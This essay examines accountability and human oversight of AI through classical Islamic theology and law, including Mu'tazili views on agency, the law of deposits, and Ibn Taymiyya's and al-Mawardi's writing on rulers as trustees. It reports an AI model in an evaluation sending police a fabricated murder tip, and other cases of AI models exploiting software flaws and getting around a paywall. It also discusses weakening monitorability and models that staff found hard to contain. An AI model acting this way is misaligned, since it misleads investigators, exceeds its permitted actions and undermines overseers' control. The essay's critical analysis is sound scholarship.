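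These texts show that a person may have to answer for effects he neither sees nor controls, but they are less helpful when the effect is a surprise. The apprentices do what the dairyman taught them, while an AI agent that misbehaves may do something its makers tried to prevent. Commentators have disagreed about whether "without knowledge" in 16:25 describes the people who mislead or the people they mislead, so the phrase does not settle whether ignorance is an excuse.

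The apprentices are also mukallafs with burdens of their own. Most writers on the subject hold that an AI system is not a mukallaf, so the hadith applies most directly to people who copy other people. If one company releases its experimental agents onto public websites and its rivals adopt the practice, the first company's managers would answer for having started it.

### If nobody intended it

*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article in the journal *Religions*, examines whether AI systems count as agents by the standards of classical theology, especially those of the Mu'tazila. It follows Abd al-Jabbar (935–1025) in defining a mukallaf as a being that is alive, capable, knowing and willing, and that can make an act occur in one way rather than another. The article concludes that AI systems only simulate agency, because they lack intention, a soul, and reason in the moral and spiritual sense,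 and that responsibility therefore remains with humans.

The article concedes that AI can "originate" outputs (*ihdath*), meaning that it can produce new things from existing material, although only God can create in the full sense. This is awkward in a Mu'tazili argument because Abd al-Jabbar called human beings the true originators of their acts to explain why they deserve praise and blame. If an AI system originated its outputs in his sense, it would be their agent. The article presumably means something weaker, and at one point it expresses doubt that AI originates anything in the way humans do.

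The article's test of intention causes a bigger problem. According to the article, an act belongs to a person because it is connected to his intention and conscious choice, and carrying it out is not enough. That excludes the machine, but when a system acts unexpectedly, its developers did not intend the act either. The test seems to release them too, which makes it unclear how humans can remain responsible. The Mu'tazila had their own concept for connecting people to the effects of their acts, tawallud, but the article does not use it.

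Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in a 2004 article on machines that learn. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour, and that the makers of learning machines increasingly cannot. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them in war would be unethical.

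Critics reply that the makers still chose to release a machine they could not predict. A zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage doesn't know whom it will bite, but he knows he shouldn't open it. This seems right, but it makes the zookeeper responsible for taking a risk, which is different from harming someone on purpose and often less wrong. It also cannot mean that every act with unpredictable results is reckless, because surgery would then always be reckless.

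AbuTaleb and colleagues compare developers to physicians, whom the Islamic tradition held liable for foreseeable harm. Developers would have to anticipate risks, build in safeguards and pay for any damage. This liability has limits, since a physician who prescribes the usual medicine is not a criminal if a patient has a reaction that no doctor had ever seen. AbuTaleb and colleagues also recognise that AI may not fit the old categories neatly. They say jurists should examine certain features before applying a classical ruling, including outputs that the programmer "neither intended nor could foresee."

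### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about the killing. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

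Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October and published its findings two days later.

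Each of the classical views gives a different account of whose act the tip was:

| View | Whose act was the tip? | What would Anthropic's staff answer for? |
|---|---|---|
| Abu al-Hudhayl | The staff's, but only if they knew how the test would produce it | The tip, or at least the decision to run the test |
| Bishr | The staff's | The tip, and any false belief that a detective formed from it |
| Mu'ammar | The model's, by its nature | Training the model as they did and putting it on live websites |
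| Thumama | Nobody's | Running the test |
| Ash'aris | God created it, as he creates everything | Their own acts in writing the instructions and starting the test |

The views differ over the tip, but under all of them people at Anthropic set up the test and must answer for doing so. Whether they did wrong therefore depends mostly on how careful they were, which is more a legal question than a theological one.

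Islamic law has rules for harm caused indirectly. In the Ottoman civil code, a man who digs a well in the public road without permission must pay if another person's animal falls in and dies, but he owes nothing if it falls into a well on his own land. Anthropic ran its test on other people's websites, which is closer to digging in the road. The code also covers harm by creatures that act of their own accord. An owner normally owes nothing for what his animal does, but he must pay if he watched it do the damage without stopping it, or let a goring bull loose after the neighbours had told him to tie it up.

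These rules make foresight central. The people who wrote the model's instructions forbade purchases and logins, so they knew it could do harm through a website. Many webpages have forms, and a model that must invent its own tasks will probably fill some of them in. The staff did not need to foresee a murder tip in particular, just as a man who digs a well need not know whose donkey will fall in. In their defence, they can point out that they banned submitting anything destructive, which might reasonably cover a lie to homicide investigators. A human assistant who ignored such a ban would bear some of the blame. The model cannot, but that does not make the staff any more careless.

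Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of misbehaviour, including cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or got around a paywall. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. That explanation does not fit the tip very well, because the form was open and Claude had no restriction to work around. A gap in the instructions explains the tip at least as well as persistence does, and the people who write the instructions can close that gap.

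The delay is harder to defend than the original mistake. The tip was in Anthropic's logs for 72 days, and the police called the time taken to detect and report it "unacceptable". On 30 July, twelve days after the tip, Anthropic published a report on other incidents in its tests. By then at the latest, like an owner whose neighbours have complained about his bull, it had good reason to check what its models had been doing in other tests.

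The company also judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". This matters for compensation, since the tip apparently caused the police little trouble and led to no innocent person's arrest. It matters much less for blame, because the staff would have been just as careless if the tip had not gone to spam and a detective had spent a week looking for the invented suspect.

Makers also answer for how they respond once they discover what their creation did. Anthropic notified the agencies involved, began changing its training and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It would owe the police an explanation even if nobody could have foreseen the model's false tip. If it restored access under the same instructions and another model sent the police a false tip, the company could not say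 this was unexpected.

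## From accountability to human oversight of AI

Anthropic's staff would have been accountable for the false tip in Philadelphia even if nobody had opened the test logs. An argument from human accountability to human oversight therefore needs another premise, probably that people cannot fulfil a trust over something they cannot understand, check or stop.

No verse of the Quran puts it this way. The nearest support is the law of deposits, under which a person who cannot keep property safe should normally decline it, and al-Sistani's rule against becoming an agent for work one cannot do. Both rules concern a person's ability before anything has gone wrong, whereas compensation comes afterwards.

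How much a keeper must understand depends on what can go wrong. A man can look after a neighbour's sealed chest without knowing what is in it, because thieves, damp and fire threaten every chest in much the same way. If the neighbour leaves him an unfamiliar animal, he needs to know what it eats and whether it bites. AI agents are more like the animal. How much they need a way to be stopped depends on the harm they could do, and a program that trades a pension fund can do more harm in an hour than one that translates menus.

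The premise does not require a person to approve each step. It also leaves people a choice, because a company that cannot oversee a system can decline to use it. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) makes a similar argument on secular grounds, that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The condition is also becoming harder to meet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people oversee the most advanced models are weakening.

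### An author who can answer

AbuTaleb and colleagues treat AI as a tool and ask engineers and executives to regard their own work as khilafah, or stewardship. They refuse to compare an AI system to a child who breaks something in a shop or a trained dog that does damage, because engineers can constrain software by design, with guardrails, certainty thresholds, verification steps and human approvals. AbuTaleb and colleagues consider a company negligent if it leaves these out to reach the market sooner.

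They also admit that even a model's creators cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer, so their confidence in design seems a little high. Still, engineers can limit the damage a model could do, for example by cutting off its access to bank accounts, without being able to explain its outputs, just as a laboratory can seal a virus in a room without knowing how it will mutate.

AbuTaleb and colleagues make a more original argument about fatwas. They conclude that independent legal reasoning presupposes accountable authorship, "not a theory of what cognition is made of." A scholar forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind a ruling and be held to it, and is personally liable for it before God and the community. Nobody can do the same for a ruling that comes straight from a model. A critic might reply that human scholars are "programmed" too, by their teachers and their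 culture. AbuTaleb and colleagues reject the materialism behind this comparison, but they think their case doesn't depend on rejecting it.

The demand for an explanation does not seem to depend on AI lacking consciousness. A future system that could trace every step from a hadith to a conclusion, and defend each one under questioning, would meet that demand whether or not it felt anything. Nor is consciousness enough to qualify someone to issue fatwas, since a bright eight-year-old is conscious and still may not issue them. Liability before God does seem to require consciousness, because it means facing reward and punishment, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish a thing that experiences nothing. Intention, in the religious sense of a sincere purpose, probably requires a mind as well.

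AbuTaleb and colleagues can say that it makes no difference whether a scholar's thinking happens in neurons or silicon, but they can't say that consciousness is irrelevant, because they rely on it elsewhere in the paper. They argue that AI can't do independent legal reasoning, partly because it lacks consciousness, and that people are liable because AI lacks sentience and will. Both arguments would fail if machines became conscious and acquired wills. Somebody would still have to explain a ruling and answer for it, although that might then be a machine.

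According to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025), the Academy's Council resolved that mentally ill people lose the legal capacity to act if they can no longer understand, discern or control what they do. The ruling is a useful comparison for AI because its test concerns what a person is able to do, although the Council had human patients in mind and could take their consciousness for granted.

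AbuTaleb and colleagues also require human scholars to do all the analysis and reasoning in a fatwa, but accountable authorship doesn't need that much. A judge may sign an opinion that her clerk drafted, and it becomes hers because she has checked it and will defend it. A mufti could adopt an AI's draft in the same way, but checking it is difficult in practice. In early 2024, evaluators found that legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 34 percent of the time. AbuTaleb and colleagues report that newer models rarely invent citations but still apply real precedents to cases they do not fit. A mufti can spot an invented book in minutes, but finding a misapplied precedent may take him nearly as long as writing the ruling himself.

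### Refusal, conscience and permission

In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) is more interested in being able to refuse AI than in supervising it. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes. He also compares AI models to the golden calf, because companies melt down humanity's art and writing into training data just as the Israelites melted down their valuables to make the calf. In his view, a good future preserves "the option to say no" to AI for individuals and whole communities, without disadvantaging those who refuse.

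This option to refuse AI protects people whom oversight often leaves out. A job applicant cannot inspect or halt the software that reads her application, but she could ask for a human reader. It is hard, however, to ensure that refusing brings no disadvantage. If a clinic can see patients within a day using AI and within three weeks without it, those who refuse AI are worse off unless the clinic hires more staff or makes everybody wait. Communities and individuals can also disagree. A town that keeps AI out of its schools takes away a blind pupil's option to use it, and Chaudhary does not explain whose choice should prevail.

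AbuTaleb and colleagues tell a story that makes talk of sorcery look hasty. When radio reached the Middle East, some influential religious scholars suspected that the voices were the devil's work. King Abdulaziz of Saudi Arabia had reciters in Mecca read the Quran on air while the scholars listened in Riyadh, more than 500 miles away, which helped win them over. The scholars learned that radio had a good use without learning how it worked. Chaudhary could fairly reply that radio, unlike AI, does not produce its own content.

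Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, sums up his answer to new technology as "yes, but". He reads khilafah in 2:30 as a mandate to develop the earth as well as protect it, and he applies that mandate to AI. He argues that institutional oversight is necessary but that reform has to begin with the individual user, since God does not change people's condition until they change themselves (13:11). In his view, AI may assist an imam, a teacher or a companion but should not replace them. His case is clearest for the imam, because leading prayer requires intention and reverence.

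Two of Abdelnour's examples suggest that individual vigilance has limits. He praises al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician whose name gave us the word "algorithm", for developing algebra to serve Quranic inheritance law. An heir who doubts such a calculation can redo it on paper. But Abdelnour also cites research showing that commercial facial recognition performed worse on women and on people with darker skin. No user could discover that from a few photographs of herself, however sincere her intentions, because it required testing the systems on many faces and comparing the results.

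Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, put even more weight on character. Writing from Gujranwala in Pakistan, they infer from 33:72 that people hold power on trust and must therefore keep AI as an instrument under their conscience. They accept AI that assists people and leaves moral direction to them, but reject it as a substitute for human judgment. Their model of a trustworthy person is someone fasting who could eat in secret but does not. In high-impact fields, they would permit AI only where people can review and contest its decisions and take responsibility for them.

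The most official text is also the most permissive. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted in Doha in May 2025, the Council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
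- It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
- Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The Council did not require human oversight or reject autonomy, and it mentioned neither amanah nor khilafah. Documentation makes checking easier, and a jurist could argue that a powerful system nobody can stop breaches the condition on security, but the Council did not make that argument. It also asked for a study of whether AI may have legal personality. Its Secretary-General, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, went further while chairing a session at a conference in Fez in April 2026, though his remark was not a ruling. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Secretary-General Chairs the Session on "Coexistence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) records that he wanted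 people to guide AI so that it serves humanity and does not dictate its course.

None of these authors rejects AI autonomy outright.

| Source | Human oversight | AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AbuTaleb and colleagues | Required of Muslim organisations that use AI in religious settings | Forbidden for fatwas |
| Chaudhary | Not his demand; he wants a protected right to refuse AI | No general ban, but nobody may impose AI on everyone |
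| Abdelnour | Necessary but not sufficient | No general ban, but AI may not replace imams, teachers or companions |
| Rehman and Khalid | Required, by people who exercise real judgment | Rejected where it displaces human conscience |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### A probability at the bedside

Oversight is harder to arrange when several people owe separate duties to the same patient. Ahmad (2026), in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, examines such a case. Brain death is the irreversible loss of all brain function, including the brainstem, though machines may keep the body going. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy broadly accepted it as death in the 1980s. Many South Asian scholars and al-Sistani disagree because they hold that a person whose heart is beating is alive. Others decline to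 rule, citing Qur'an 17:85, where God tells people they know only a little about the spirit.

Developers have trained AI systems on recordings of brain activity to estimate how conscious a patient is. They built them for patients with disorders of consciousness, who are not brain-dead, but Ahmad reports that researchers increasingly evaluate the systems as confirmatory tests for brain death. He imagines a system that gives an 87% probability that the brain has irreversibly lost its integrative function and a 13% probability that some activity remains.

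Ahmad describes Islamic end-of-life ethics as dividing authority among three people. The guardian protects the patient's welfare within Islamic law rather than guessing what the patient would have wanted. The physician holds her own amanah, independent of what the patient or the family prefers. A jurist advises in complex cases. Ahmad sets out these duties when discussing software that predicts patients' wishes, but they are just as useful for deciding what to do about the 13%.

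The physician has to find out whether the 13% reflects the patient or the equipment, perhaps by repeating the examination. She should also know that developers trained these systems mostly on data from European and North American patients. The jurist has to say what counts as death and whether the remaining doubt prevents a declaration. Scholars disagree about the criterion, so no scan can settle that. The guardian must then consider what would serve the patient. If the physician only reads the percentages to the family and asks them to decide, she is leaving her own part of the work to them.

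Jurists grade evidence, in descending order, as certainty, dominant probability, doubt or conjecture, and they want clear proof for something as grave as a death. Ahmad places an AI score above doubt but below proof. The closest precedent is DNA testing. In 2002 the Muslim World League's council of jurists accepted that DNA gives certain or nearly certain results, but only as support for the established ways of proving paternity. An AI score might likewise be used to corroborate the physician's findings. Saudi Arabia already requires a recording of the brain's electrical activity before doctors may diagnose brain death.

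In practice, the 13% can delay a declaration of death but the 87% is not enough to make one, because jurists presume that a patient is alive until they have equally strong evidence of death. This caution may harm another patient who is waiting for an organ. It also needs a limit, because a statistical system may never output exactly zero. If any remaining probability were enough to block a declaration, doctors using the system could never declare anyone dead. Bedside examinations also have an error rate, though doctors don't record it on the chart. Ahmad sets no threshold and calls on Islamic bioethicists to work out when a machine's probabilities are sufficient.

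He also holds that an Islamic legal process cannot adjudicate a decision that nobody can explain. The DNA precedent suggests a less strict rule, since judges can rely on authorised laboratories and repeated independent analyses without following the chemistry. Under that rule, somebody must be able to explain why the method is reliable and what kinds of errors it makes, but perhaps not how it produced each result.

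### Rubber stamps and better machines

A hospital could comply with all this on paper by having a tired doctor click "confirm" on whatever the system recommends. Critics can reasonably object that such a person oversees nothing. Rehman and Khalid agree, writing, "Presence is not the same as responsibility." In their view, oversight is real only if the person uses her own judgment and is willing to refuse a result that is efficient but wrong.

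A doctor with ninety seconds per case and no access to the scans cannot oversee an AI properly, however willing she is. Rehman and Khalid partly allow for this, since they accept that human weakness makes outward rules necessary too. Employers who claim to have human oversight therefore owe the overseer time, information and protection if she refuses to sign off. They can also test whether she is really checking by adding known errors to her queue and counting how many she catches. If she misses most of them, the managers who rely on her signature are more accountable than she is.

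Even a careful reviewer may trust fluent answers too easily. AbuTaleb and colleagues recommend that reviewers be as suspicious as the early hadith critics, who put the burden of proof on whoever transmitted a report. Those critics could not know a narrator's thoughts, so they examined his life and his record. A reviewer can likewise judge an opaque model by how well it has done on cases with known answers. She will have to repeat this check often, because a developer can change a model overnight, while a narrator's character seldom changes so quickly.

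Another objection is that human judgment may be worse than the machine's. Ahmad cites estimates that doctors relying on bedside assessment alone were wrong about 40% of the time when distinguishing unresponsive patients from minimally conscious ones. He also cites a review which found that people who speak for incapacitated patients identify the patients' wishes with an accuracy close to chance. If a machine does better, insisting on a human decision could harm the people the trust is supposed to protect. Rehman and Khalid answer a related worry, that conscience is unreliable, by saying that people must train it through worship and self-examination. Such training may make a doctor more honest, but it will not help her read a brain recording more accurately.

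A better reply is that people can oversee a system without making its decisions. A hospital could let the more accurate system distinguish between the two groups of patients, but still audit its results against later evidence and withdraw it if its performance declined. Doctors who overruled it on a hunch might only add errors. The objection counts against requiring human approval in every case, but not against having people who check the system and can stop it.

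Predicting a patient's wishes is less straightforward, because the guardian's duty is to serve the patient's welfare, not to guess accurately. He might still want to know that his mother dreaded ventilators, and he could learn this from software. With fatwas, AbuTaleb and colleagues could concede that a machine was right more often than most muftis and still require a human author. Some Muslims would then have no answer when they might have had one that was probably correct. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a delayed fatwa rarely threatens a community's faith, while wrong guidance undermines it. However, a patient whom doctors wrongly judge to be unaware may not be able to wait.

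## Authority as a trust, applied to those who control AI

A hospital can stop using an AI system that performs badly, but it has no say in how the developer trains the next one. The developer's executives hold a kind of power that Muslim jurists discussed mostly in connection with caliphs, governors and judges. Many jurists regarded such power as amanah, a trust, which an official could betray much as a neighbour can by misusing property left in his care.

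### A verse for rulers and a verse for subjects

In Quran 4:58, God commands people to return trusts to their owners and to judge others justly. In 4:59, he tells believers to obey him, the Messenger and "those charged with authority among you". Classical political writers commonly cited 4:59 to prove that people must obey their rulers, according to Bori's *One or Two Versions of al-Siyāsa al-sharʿiyya of Ibn Taymiyya* (2016). Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), a jurist of the Sunni Hanbali school, began with 4:58 instead. In *al-Siyasa al-shar'iyya*, a short treatise on governing by religious law, he read 4:58 as being about rulers and 4:59 as being about their subjects, who must obey a ruler who does his duty.

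Al-Tabari had already applied Qur'an 4:58 to rulers, mainly to tell them not to mismanage people's money. Ibn Taymiyya thought rulers held public offices on trust as well. In his view, a ruler returns the money by spending it on public needs, such as judges' salaries, dams and bridges, and returns an office by giving it to the best person available. Ibn Taymiyya wrote that, with public money, men in authority are "agents, representatives and trustees, not owners".

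A hadith in Muslim's collection makes the same connection between office and trust. Abu Dharr, a Companion famous for his honesty, asked the Prophet for a post. The Prophet told him that he was weak, that office is a trust, and that on the Day of Resurrection it will bring regret to everyone except those who took it rightfully and did what it required. In another version, the Prophet advised him not to take charge of even two people, or of an orphan's property. Abu Dharr's weakness made him unsuitable despite his honesty, because an honest man can still lose an orphan's money.

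### Strength and trustworthiness

Ibn Taymiyya looked for officials who were strong and trustworthy. He took these qualities from Quran 28:26, where a woman gives them as the reason her father should hire Moses. Strength means competence, which varies with the job. A commander needs courage, experience and cunning, while a judge has to know what is just and be able to enforce his rulings. A trustworthy official fears God more than he fears people and will not bend the law for money.

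Few candidates are both very competent and very honest, so Ibn Taymiyya gave rules for which quality to put first. In war, competence comes first. He cited Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of his school, who preferred a strong but sinful commander to a pious but weak one, because the sinner's strength benefits all Muslims and his sins harm only himself, whereas the pious man's weakness harms everybody. For looking after money, honesty comes first. Collecting taxes takes both, so a ruler can pair a forceful collector with an honest clerk. If no candidate is suitable, the ruler appoints the best one he can find, but he must also work to improve matters, just as a debtor who cannot pay must try to earn the money.

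Ahmad's reasoning works only if the commander's sins stay private. An AI executive who drinks too much at home may be like Ahmad's commander, but one who lies about test results is not, because the lie puts other people in danger. Running an AI company is therefore closer to tax collecting, and needs both qualities.

Recent writing on AI has concentrated on honesty. *Al-Ghazali's principle of trust* (Serevan, 2025) argues that existing frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act, set out values without giving people an inner motive to follow them. In Serevan's view, leaders who expect to account to God would have that motive and would introduce measures such as audit trails. This is plausible for believers, though Serevan acknowledges having no empirical evidence. But Serevan also describes amanah as fulfilling obligations without supervision, and suggests that leaders who practise it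 can gain a competitive advantage, which is an odd incentive for people who are supposed to act sincerely.

Serevan also cites *Counsel for Kings* for al-Ghazali's views on rulers. Adam reports that the historian Patricia Crone doubted that al-Ghazali wrote its second part, on the art of government. This barely weakens the argument, which relies mostly on another of his works. The argument's neglect of competence is a more serious problem, because a sincere executive who cannot control a dangerous system is in Abu Dharr's position.

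### Supervision, consultation and removal

Jurists who valued honesty still wanted supervision. Al-Mawardi (d. 1058), a Shafi'i judge in Baghdad, listed ten duties of a caliph in his handbook on government. They include defending the territory, settling disputes, collecting only lawful taxes and appointing reliable officials. The tenth is to supervise affairs in person. A caliph may not leave everything to others while he enjoys himself, or even while he worships, because an honest man may turn traitor and a sincere adviser may deceive him.

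This last duty is especially relevant to companies that use AI to build AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors. Executives who let one model test the next and read only its summary would neglect al-Mawardi's tenth duty, even if every summary so far had been accurate.

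Al-Mawardi also wrote that a caliph could lose his office if he lost his moral integrity, for example by openly giving in to his desires, or if a physical or mental disability left him unable to govern. He also discussed a caliph whose own aide had taken control of him, as happened in Baghdad, where a dynasty of military commanders dominated the caliphs. The caliph could leave the aide in place if he governed justly, but otherwise had to find someone to end the aide's control. However, al-Mawardi gave no procedure for deciding that a caliph had forfeited his office, or for removing one who refused to go.

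Consultation, or *shura*, was a gentler check. God praises people who conduct their affairs by consultation (42:38) and tells the Prophet to consult his followers (3:159). Ibn Taymiyya thought no ruler could do without it. Jurists have disagreed about whether a ruler must follow the advice he gets, and many modern writers say that he must, since otherwise he could simply ignore it.

*Hisba*, the public enforcement of right conduct, gave some officials the power to inspect. A market inspector checked weights and measures and looked for fraud. According to al-Mawardi, he could act without a complaint and draw his pay from the public treasury. He could not normally pry into hidden wrongdoing, but al-Mawardi made an exception where waiting would allow irreparable harm, as when a reliable person reports that a man has taken someone away to kill him. In 1378, a scribe copied Ibn Taymiyya's treatise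 and Ibn Taymiyya's tract on hisba into the same volume.

### Who appoints the people in charge?

None of these writers had companies in mind, but their questions about rulers can also be asked of an AI company: who appointed its leaders, for whom do they hold power, are they competent, and who can remove them? Anthropic is a useful test because its filing describes its arrangements in detail. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* reports that the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, and that the filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. According to iFeng's *Anthropic Nears Its Listing* (2026), a Chinese news report, the trust's chair comes from global health, and its other members are a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert and a physicist. When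 a seat on the trust becomes vacant, the remaining members choose the replacement.

Al-Mawardi might not have objected to such a small circle. He allowed a caliph to name his successor, and reported that some jurists thought a single qualified elector was enough. But he expected electors to be just and to know what the office required. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. In Ibn Taymiyya's terms, he is questioning its strength. The members' experience probably equips them to judge whether executives are honest, but it is less clear that they could tell whether a model is dangerous without relying on the people they are supposed to supervise.

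Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' interests with a wider good. This partly answers the question of whom they hold power for, but the public cannot appoint or dismiss them. An orphan cannot dismiss his guardian either, so classical law put guardians under a judge's supervision.

Removal is more complicated. The trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders fill three. But for one of the trust's seats, a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, can refuse to approve the trust's nominee or its decision to dismiss the director without proof of misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of employees. The trust can therefore fill only three seats without challenge, the same number as the founders. The vote gives consultation real force, but only employees, whose jobs depend on the company,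 take part.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out shortly before the filing that the agreement governing the trust was not public. That makes it hard for outsiders to know how shareholders might dissolve the trust. Al-Mawardi's caliphs had the opposite problem, since everyone knew the grounds for removal but nobody had a procedure.

Governments also hold power over AI, and even in a democracy, where voters can remove them, an official decision can still breach the trust. Ibn Taymiyya said officials must not behave like kings who give to those they love and refuse those they hate. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports similar complaints from American investors and executives, who wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case government decisions about who could use the most advanced models. A government may have good reasons to restrict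 a dangerous model, but unless it publishes its criteria, nobody can tell whether it acted out of caution or favouritism.

### What competence does the task demand?

Strength depends on the task, and controlling AI becomes harder as models improve. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

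The sources are anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders cannot check how bad the problem is. An outside review of older models gives some independent evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of July, there had been a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

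Together, the two accounts are worrying. If the July models were safe mostly because they were weak, their safety does not show that much stronger models will be safe, or that the executives responsible for them can control stronger ones. By Ibn Taymiyya's standard, executives should therefore have to show their competence again for each substantially more capable model.

METR's work resembles hisba, but its inspectors have much less power than al-Mawardi's. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A market inspector who needed a grocer's permission to report false scales could not reliably hold him to account. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, which drew on extensive non-public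 data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR again judged the risk to have been low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, and it admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The criticism is fair about METR's power, since METR cannot halt a project. But the October reviewers did publish findings unwelcome to the company, and material missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. An inspector who can only look is better than none, provided nobody mistakes inspection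 for control. Al-Mawardi's exception for irreparable harm could support giving a public body the right to enter and inspect AI companies, because their most dangerous work may happen long before they sell anything.

### Doubting that one can keep the trust

Abu Dharr never got the post, so he had nothing to give back, but executives and engineers who doubt that they can control a model already have it. Under the law of deposits, a keeper who can no longer protect the property should return it to the owner, or to a judge if the owner is away. There is no obvious owner to whom an AI company could return its power over the public, and giving a dangerous model to everyone would hardly count as returning a trust.

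Keeping the model inside the company is one option under discussion, but the same people would still control it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It also gives a few insiders sole use of the model's abilities, which entrusts them with more when they are least sure they can fulfil that trust. A warehouse keeper who doubts his locks should stop taking in goods while he repairs them. For an AI company, this suggests pausing the training of more powerful models until its staff can control the ones they have, and telling the authorities about the problem in the meantime.

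There is some precedent for slowing down. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety. Anthropic said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. In November its spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

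Companies have a serious argument for continuing to build AI. According to an explanation reported by Fortune (2026), they do so partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Ibn Taymiyya's rule about the best available candidate seems to support them, and he criticized people so anxious to avoid wrongdoing that they neglected their duties. The Quran also shows a good man seeking power when Joseph asks the king of Egypt to put him in charge of the storehouses because he is a knowledgeable guardian (12:55). Al-Qurtubi concluded that someone may seek an office if he knows he can hold it justly and nobody else can.

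The comparison with Joseph fails in an important respect, because the famine was coming whether or not he took the job, whereas AI companies help create the danger they offer to protect people from. They can reply that their rivals would create it anyway, and there is some evidence for this. When Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department over military use of its models, OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But a company that uses this reply should be able to show that its own work makes the outcome better, and it should not be the only judge of whether it is the best available candidate. Joseph had to persuade a king, and in another well-known hadith the Prophet declined to appoint people who asked for office.

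Employees have fewer options. Fortune reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Resigning ends a person's part in the work, but it may also remove someone who would have objected to later decisions. Ibn Taymiyya said good officials must tell their superiors about people's needs and steer them away from corruption. That is a reason to stay as long as the superiors listen. An engineer has a much stronger reason to resign if their warnings change nothing and their work makes an uncontrolled model stronger.

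### "But it is our company"

Executives can object that a company is not a state. A caliph spends the public's money, but a company's founders and investors paid for its computers. Ibn Taymiyya's phrase "trustees, not owners" seems to exclude them, since they are owners. People also don't expect the owner of a private business, such as a bakery, to let the town choose his successor.

AbuTaleb and colleagues reply that power over other people creates the trust, based on the hadith about shepherds. They also discuss Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. A platform may not be legally liable for a harmful post that its software promoted, but they write that "Legal immunity, in this sense, does not equate to ethical innocence". By the same reasoning, a company's legal title to a model does not determine what it owes to the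 people the model affects.

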